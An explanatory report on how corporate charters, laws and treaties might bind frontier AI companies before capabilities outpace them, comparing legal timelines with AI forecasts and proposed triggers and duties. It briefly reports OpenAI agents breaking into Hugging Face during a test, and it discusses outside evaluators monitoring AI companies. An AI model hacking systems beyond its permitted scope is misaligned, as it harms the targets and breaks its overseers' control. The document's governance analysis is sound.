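# Binding frontier AI in time: what corporate charters, laws and treaties can commit companies and states to

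## What a corporate charter, a statute and a treaty can bind

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Limits on what these companies may build can take several legal forms. A company can publish a safety policy, which sets out what it will do at given levels of risk and which it can rewrite itself. It can also put a clause into its corporate charter, the certificate of incorporation that it files with a state and that binds its directors and shareholders until they amend it. OpenAI's 2018 "Charter" is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter. A legislature can pass a statute, and countries can conclude a treaty.

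Corporate charters, statutes and treaties all face a problem of timing. AI models improve from month to month, and a limit that takes effect after a company has built a dangerous system comes too late to govern it. A company can issue a policy in a day, while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten years to come into effect. Whether binding limits can take effect in time depends on what each instrument can bind and how quickly people can adopt or revoke it.

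### How a company is governed

American company law is mostly state law, and founders choose which state to incorporate in. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that registers its shares for sale to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. Delaware is a common choice, which is why *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, focuses on its law.

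Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a charter must contain little more than a name, a registered address, the classes of shares, and a purpose, which can be simply "any lawful act or activity". The bylaws set working rules on matters such as meetings and the choice of officers, and may not contradict the charter. Shareholders can change the bylaws by vote, and the charter can give the directors the same power.

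The board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Officers, such as the chief executive, handle daily business under the board. Shareholders do not run the business, as the online textbook Open Casebook stresses. Their main power is to choose the directors. By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause. But under section 141 of the Delaware Code, the charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause.

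Anthropic has made heavy use of this freedom. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes two special voting shares, meaning shares with voting or veto rights out of proportion to any economic stake. The single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elect and remove a majority of the board. The single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and holders of the ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%.

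Directors must put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty) and inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care). *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's guide to its company law, explains that they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the public at large. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Courts generally defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, so a judge will not normally ask whether it was wise to train a particular model.

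Two further rules make it harder to hold directors liable. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, so a board that trusted its safety team's mistaken assurance would have a good defence. A charter can also free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. The general duties therefore do little to slow a company that wants to build quickly, so anyone who wants the charter to impose a limit has to write that limit into it.

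### What a charter clause can do, and how it ends

Delaware law gives charter drafters a lot of room. A charter can restrict the powers of the company, the directors or the shareholders, as long as the restriction does not conflict with state law. It can require a larger vote for a given decision than the statute does, and it can transfer some of the board's powers to someone else. The most useful provision for AI may be section 102(d) of the Delaware Code, which lets most charter clauses depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body". The charter must state clearly how those facts affect the clause. A drafter could write a duty that begins when a training run passes a stated size, or when an outside evaluator reports a certain test result.

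Directors and shareholders can together remove provisions they put in a charter. Open Casebook warns that a charter is not a "forever" contract. The board must first propose an amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Section 242 of the Delaware Code adds two protections. A class of shares gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. If the charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, removing that requirement takes the same larger vote.

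The second protection is narrower than it may look. If a charter bans a certain kind of training outright but has no special rule on amendment, an ordinary majority can delete the ban. To make the ban last, the drafter must add a rule that changing it requires, say, a two-thirds vote. Section 242 protects that added rule.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, can hear suits to interpret or enforce a charter. But a plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a claim, and normally only the company and its shareholders have it under a charter. A citizen who fears the company's next model has no claim. Section 110 also lets a board adopt emergency bylaws that operate despite the charter during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or a comparable catastrophe. The provision exists mainly so that a scattered board can still meet and act, and it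 is doubtful that it could suspend a safety limit. A careful drafter would still want to address it, since a catastrophe is when the limit would matter.

A statute binds every company within its reach, whether or not the company agrees, and the legislature can give a regulator or an attorney general the power to enforce it. Later legislatures can repeal it, usually by ordinary majority. They can also change the statutes that charters depend on. Delaware's legislature revised section 242 with effect from 1 August 2026. That change only concerned votes on the number of authorised shares, but a later one could go further.

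### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty, sets out the basic rules but did not take effect until January 1980. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

Negotiators first agree on a text, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signing expresses support and, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, obliges a state only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. A signatory accepts the full treaty as binding when it ratifies it. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before ratifying what the Constitution counts as a treaty. Even after a state ratifies,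 the treaty does not bind it until the treaty enters into force, which may happen later. The text usually sets the condition for entry into force, often a minimum number of ratifications.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed that day. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but only the EU's ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention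 on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states.

Part of the delay is ordinary procedure, such as parliamentary votes and legal review. Portfolio also reports the view of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". In his view, it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mostly as a signal, and governments get credit for signing without having to change much at home. The delay has come even though the convention demands little of AI companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. One slow treaty proves little about the next, and a serious accident might make governments act faster. But a treaty that capped the training of new models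 would require far more of them, and it would be rash to plan on it moving faster without such an accident.

States can also withdraw from most modern treaties after a period of notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

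### Why a treaty reaches a company only through national law

Suppose the United States and China ratified a treaty that capped the size of training runs, and an American company exceeded the cap. The company would not have breached the treaty, because only the two states are parties to it. China's complaint would be against the United States, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using gaps in its own law as an excuse. Stopping the company would be a matter of American law and would usually require a statute. American courts do apply some treaties, called "self-executing", without one, but they do so because the US constitution makes treaties part of national law.

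The declarations in the Overheid.nl record show how much this leaves to each state. The European Union has declared that it will apply the Council of Europe convention to private actors through the AI Act, its general regulation on AI. Norway will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to them, according to its declaration, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Under the same treaty, a company active in all three places would face a long and detailed regulation in the EU and as yet unspecified measures in Ukraine.

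A treaty limit on frontier AI requires two sets of decisions, one between governments and one inside every state that hosts a frontier company. This takes time, but it has the advantage that a domestic limit can remain in force after the state leaves the treaty. Withdrawal does not by itself repeal the statute that the state passed to carry out the treaty, unless the statute provides for that.

### Four questions for any commitment

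Commitments called "binding" differ in what they require, what triggers them, who can enforce them, and who can change them and by what vote. A trigger is a measurable event that brings a duty into effect, such as a test result, an incident or the crossing of a compute threshold, which is a set number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The table compares one example of each instrument on these four points. The safety policy and the charter clause are invented, but the AI Act and the convention are real.

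| Example | What it requires | What triggers it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it, and by what vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy: "We will not release a model that could help build a biological weapon until our safeguards pass a test" | Holding back a release | The company's own test result | Normally nobody outside the company, though a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deception | The company, by whatever internal process it has chosen |
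| Charter clause: no training run above a stated size unless two thirds of the directors agree | A special board vote | A compute threshold | The company or its shareholders, in the Court of Chancery | Two thirds of the directors, then a majority of the outstanding voting stock, plus any class whose rights the change would harm |
| Statute: the EU AI Act's notification rule for the largest general-purpose models | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission, with fines | The European Parliament by majority and the Council of the EU by qualified majority; the Commission can adjust the threshold if neither objects |
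| Treaty: the Council of Europe's AI convention | Measures by each state to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No measurable event; the duty starts with entry into force | Other parties, by diplomacy; the planned conference of the parties is not a court and cannot impose penalties | The parties, by agreement; each can also leave on notice |

Moving down the table, the answers get stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The invented charter clause restricts training more directly than the real statute or the real treaty, but only insiders can enforce it. Under the AI Act, an outside enforcer can impose fines, but the rule in the table only requires a company to report. The convention would be hard to amend but fairly easy to leave.

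General rules don't settle every question about a charter, so the company's own documents have to be checked. Under Delaware's default rule, the holder of Anthropic's Class T share would get a separate vote on any amendment that harmed the share's rights, which would seem to give the trust a veto. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

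In December 2026 the limits on frontier AI consist mostly of company promises, backed by some state and EU law. The promises are conditional. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. No binding treaty limits the development of frontier models. The Council of Europe's convention contains no such limit, and in late October it still needed four more ratifications to enter into force. China has sponsored a separate agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aims are cooperation and global governance. In July, 29 countries signed it in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* now counts 38 founding members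 and reports that China was the first to ratify. The Russian site Клерк.ру says the agreement entered into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree approving the agreement, so the date is unconfirmed. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has therefore taken on no obligation under the agreement.

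## Estimating whether there is enough time

One way to estimate whether a limit on frontier AI can come in time is to compare the time from today until AI systems gain a given ability with the time a rule takes to become enforceable. The second period runs from the rule's first proposal until a court, a regulator or another state can act on a breach. Nobody knows either length in advance, but forecasts give a range for the first, and past laws and treaties give a range for the second.

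### How fast AI is advancing

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

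The pace has picked up since. METR extended its set of tasks in early 2026, and according to the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, the new data implied growth of about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures don't show a slowdown so far. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in this update the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

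These figures are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the limit of its ability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unlike real work and that METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people.

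METR's November update partly answers the complaint about realism, with mixed results on the new tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but find it much harder to train them to choose a promising research direction.

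Data from inside the companies also suggest that the benchmark overstates what the models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. That is quick progress, but the agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, while METR's chart gives the best models a 50% chance of completing a week's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes on Google's, and that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33.

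A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take only a year and a half at 3.6 months each. If Naam is right only about the current level of ability, AI's ability on real work is about 18 months behind what the benchmarks imply. But he also argues that the horizon on real work is growing far more slowly than the benchmarks imply, and in that case the delay gets longer every month.

AI may also be speeding up its own development, which would make past doubling times a poor guide. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that using AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing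 power did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle how much AI contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### What the forecasters expect

METR's report on Anthropic changed some forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments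 deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecast rests on several methods, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the largest influence was METR's redacted report, so any error in it carries over to the forecast. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling mistakes. They now rely less on METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would mean AI could replace a company's programmers.

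Others who take the risk seriously are a little more cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timeline an outlier and reports that most people in AI safety still expect extreme risks in a few years.

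OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies miss targets and have reasons to announce ambitious ones. But the target shows what OpenAI is trying to build and roughly when a regulator should be ready for it.

The slower forecasts concern broader abilities. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel in April and May about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. The institute has warned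 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, fell in between. In late July, its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028. Such a system must pass tests that include a Turing test and a video game. They expected the first "general AI system" in October 2032, under a stricter definition that also requires assembling a model car. The Metaculus and institute figures predate METR's report on Anthropic, so they may have changed since.

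The forecasts differ partly in their definitions, since a system could replace AI researchers before it could outdo every lawyer and accountant. But this doesn't explain a gap of twenty years. Lifland and his colleagues also expect automated research to speed up all later AI progress, while the institute's median expert apparently doesn't expect such rapid acceleration. Some abilities have already arrived. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as METR confirmed in August, so any rule meant to precede autonomous hacking will come late.

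### How long laws and treaties have taken

The table gives dates for seven laws and treaties and one set of voluntary norms. The last column shows when someone could first act on a breach or, for some treaties, when the first inspections or limits began.

| Instrument | First proposal | Text agreed | Entry into force | Proposal to force | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | Fines for banned uses from August 2025; powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 |
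| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | Civil penalties available from January 2026 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | July 1963 | October 1963 | 9½ years | No outside enforcer; states watch each other |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 11½ years | First full inspection agreement in force in February 1972 |
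| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 29 years | First inspections in June 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Almost 6 years | First production limits in July 1989 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 | May 2024 | Not in force in late October 2026 | Over 7 years so far | None |
| UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace | 2004 | 2015 | Never binding | – | None |

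These times depend a good deal on the starting point. The test ban's time starts with a call by India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, for a halt to testing, years before formal talks. California's starts with the bill that passed. Counting instead from the introduction of SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would almost double California's time to 23 months.

The totals also don't show how long each stage took, which varied widely between treaties. Governments argued about nuclear tests for nine years, but American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the final text in under two weeks in July 1963. The treaty entered into force less than three months later. States took some 24 years to agree on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention and more than four further years to bring it into force. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol lasted nine months,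 but its first limits began almost two years after states had agreed on them.

In the EU, agreement took 37 months, and powers over general-purpose models took effect 26 months after that. Lawmakers chose the second wait, which gave companies time to prepare and the European Commission time to hire staff and write guidance. A legislature in more of a hurry could shorten that wait, but it couldn't shorten a dispute between rival states in the same way.

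Lawmakers can also lengthen the wait after a law has passed, because a majority can vote to postpone the dates in it. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for many "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, six days before they were due to begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment did not change the start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

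The UN talks on cyber norms show that states can negotiate for years without accepting a binding obligation. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and spent a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 the group produced 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next group deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war. The UN then ran two rival processes, and both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A permanent body has since taken over, but the norms are still voluntary. More time would probably not have helped, because the main powers disagreed about which obligations they wanted to accept.

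### Comparing the two clocks

In the case of the EU's AI Act, about 63 months passed between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the start of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it would double nine times in that period (63 ÷ 7 = 9), and the tasks that AI could complete would become roughly 500 times longer (2⁹ = 512).

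A legal process of *T* months spans growth of 2^(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months. Because *d* is in the exponent, small changes to it have large effects. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same 63 months give 17.5 doublings and growth of about 185,000-fold. METR's measurements suggest that growth has been faster than a seven-month doubling time implies. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. The best models reached a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week and 600 times as long, in about three and a half years, although METR changed its tasks during that period.

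The example shows how much can change while lawmakers are at work, and therefore how risky it is to write a rule around current models. But a law does not become useless as fast as AI improves. A duty to report serious accidents applies just as well to a model that works for a week as to one that works for a minute. The example is also not a forecast of danger, because a model that can complete tasks 500 times longer is not 500 times more dangerous, and the horizon leaves out much of what matters in real work. The starting date is debatable too, because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

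Comparing legal timelines with the forecasts is more useful for planning. Suppose that work on a new rule begins in January 2027. At California's pace, it would take effect in January 2028, probably too late for the superhuman researcher that Lifland and his colleagues expect, but two months before OpenAI's target. If an agreement moved from formal talks to its first limits as fast as the Montreal Protocol did, those limits would apply from August 2029. At the AI Act's pace, the date would be April 2032, six months before Metaculus' date for general AI. A treaty as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would enter into force in 2038, still well before the Forecasting Research Institute's median. At the Chemical Weapons Convention's pace, the date would be in the mid-2050s, too late on all these forecasts.

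Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should nothing decisive happen that year. This gives lawmakers a reason to pass a narrow statute now and start on a treaty at the same time, since waiting for forecasters to agree would use up the time they disagree about.

### Is law always too slow?

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules for it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he co-edited, he gives two causes. Much law is written as if society and technology stood still, so it soon becomes outdated, and the institutions that could update it, including legislatures, agencies and courts, have become slower.

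The AI Act's history fits the first cause well. The second is harder to accept as a general rule, because governments can move quickly when they want to. After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force six months later, on 27 October. In 2021, the EU's rules for digital Covid certificates went from proposal to application in under four months. With a deadline approaching, the law that postponed the AI Act's duties took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

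These agreements were easier to reach than a limit on frontier AI would be. Everyone had seen the harm from Chernobyl, and the convention only required states to notify each other. The Covid certificate let people travel again, which most governments already wanted. Negotiators finished the test ban quickly partly because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. A treaty on reporting AI accidents could perhaps be agreed about as quickly, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A cap on training would require leading companies and their governments to give up much more, so the fast cases give little reason to expect one within months.

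Acting quickly also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and investors depend on it, and change has become difficult.

Frontier AI now shows signs of both problems. The Commission proposed its law early enough to have leverage, but the proposal did not cover general-purpose models at all. Five years later, Moran reported that Anthropic had a market value of around $2 trillion after its stock market debut. Many investors stood to lose from a strict limit. Developers' own staff also depend on the technology. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer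 to one version of the question was 40% of their team's headcount.

Collingridge did not think better prediction would solve the dilemma. He advised governments to prefer choices they could correct later. For AI, that would favour rules with thresholds that a regulator can adjust as evidence comes in. But a government under pressure can loosen such rules as easily as it can tighten them.

### The case that there is plenty of time

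In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as much, and about as gradually, as electricity or the internet did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. A new model may appear every few months, but hospitals, banks and factories take years to reorganise around one, and safety rules slow adoption further in the riskiest settings. They therefore expect the large effects to take decades, which would give courts, regulators and insurers enough time to learn from smaller failures. They would rather build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, than impose drastic limits based on guesses about superintelligence.

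Recent evidence gives this view some support. Agents at OpenAI and Google are much less reliable on real work than on benchmarks, and the models METR tested did poorly on tasks that needed judgment. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by their weakness on open-ended tasks.

The argument is strongest for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as the loss of jobs. It is weaker where a single developer can cause the harm. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without other organisations first reorganising around AI, and a company can use AI to speed up its own research without selling anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that one break-in is far from a catastrophe and that defenders also get better tools. That may well be right, but it depends on defenders keeping up, which slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't guarantee.

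### Slowing AI to gain time

Governments can try to make binding rules faster, or they and the companies can slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing development in a 12 September essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage quoted by Moran, he wrote that if a slowdown added "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, researchers could use that time to reduce the risk greatly. He was referring to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, but lawmakers could use the time too. Lifland and his colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

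Even a partial slowdown would improve the chance that a rule fits the models that exist when it takes effect. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth over a two-year legislative process is about a hundredfold. If companies slowed to the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be about elevenfold.

A slowdown itself needs an agreement, because a company that slows alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. For this reason, Anthropic has offered to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The accord that technology companies made with the White House in September is voluntary, and its pledges, which cover monitoring, auditors and board oversight, do not require anyone to slow down. At the UN that month, the American president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI. AI100, a Stanford project that reviews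 the state of AI, concluded in November that international safety talks had made no progress since the first summit in 2023, according to Kommersant. It blamed the United States and China for treating AI as a race that each must win.

A first agreement to slow down could be much simpler than a full treaty. It would need only a handful of companies at the start, and it could expire after a year and leave the harder questions open, as the test ban did. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a company can stop some of its work for weeks without waiting for its rivals. Amodei has meanwhile turned to Congress and the state legislatures. In December he published a second essay with five elements for AI legislation, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. But a slowdown among American companies alone would give Chinese developers a chance to catch up, and the longer it lasted, the more it would depend on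 China joining in.

How much lawmakers can do with an extra year or two depends on what they start with. That time would have covered California's whole process, or the Montreal Protocol's formal talks and entry into force, but less than half of the time the EU took to get from its first proposal to its powers over general-purpose models.

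## Choosing the trigger, the duty and the decision-maker

A commitment to limit AI development, whether in a charter, statute or treaty, has to specify what triggers the duty, what the duty requires and who decides that it has been triggered. The best evidence on how these choices work comes from the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2023 and have since had to apply them to models that approached or crossed the policies' thresholds.

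### What should start the duty

| Trigger | How measurable it is | How soon it goes stale | What people would dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Easy to measure, even before training starts | Within a year or two, as developers need less compute for the same ability | Which stages of training count towards the total |
| Capability test | Hard to judge near the threshold | Sometimes within months, once models pass the whole test | Whether passing shows real danger |
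| Incident | Easy to observe once somebody notices it | Slowly | How serious it was and who caused it |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Hard, because it depends on the definition | Slowly, if the definition holds up | What counts as the AI's contribution |

Compute is the only one of the four that can easily start a duty before a model exists, because a company can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Outsiders still need a way to check that figure. A fixed threshold also weakens as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about an eighth as much compute in two years, after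 three halvings, and the new model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Capability tests come closer to what people worry about, so Anthropic built its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around them. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) called its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

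A drafter can reduce this problem by changing the burden of proof, so that the duty starts when a company cannot rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. It did not decide that the model had them until 1 September, so a duty that required proof would have started 25 days later. But the earlier trigger will sometimes stop work on a model that turns out to be harmless.

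Incidents are harder to dispute, but they come after some harm, and a company that monitors its models less will find fewer of them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. A drafter could apply this by making a serious incident at one company trigger the duty at all of them.

The share of research done by AI would track the danger that most worries Amodei, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. But the share depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The code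 figure would have passed a 50% threshold, but the research figure would have been far below it.

Anthropic's own policy uses speed instead. Its threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities. Even so, outsiders would struggle to apply the test. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up doesn't show whether the company has reached the threshold, because METR measured the speed-up against a later period than the policy uses. METR's plausible range was also wide enough for both the company and its critics to claim to be right.

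Combining triggers would be sensible. A low compute threshold could determine which models need testing, the test results could determine which duties apply, and an incident could trigger the strictest duties without further testing.

### What the duty can require

The lightest duty is to publish. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values these reports but doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy California's law.

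A duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences, since the major developers already test their models before release. Regulators or other overseers can learn more from a duty to report to them than from a duty to publish, because a confidential report can include details that would help attackers or competitors if made public.

Outside evaluators can check what a company tells the public. Amodei proposes that each frontier company give "embedded" evaluators, such as METR's staff, continuing access like that of employees. They would examine the company's training process as well as its finished models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, his proposal would let the evaluators publish their main findings, and describe the access they had received, without the company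 editing the text.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Both companies have since let evaluators in. But Mowshowitz finds that evaluators have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. For example, most of the best evidence in METR's report on Anthropic is redacted. Because "employee-like access" is too vague for a binding clause, the drafter should list the systems and records that evaluators may see and say who decides on redactions.

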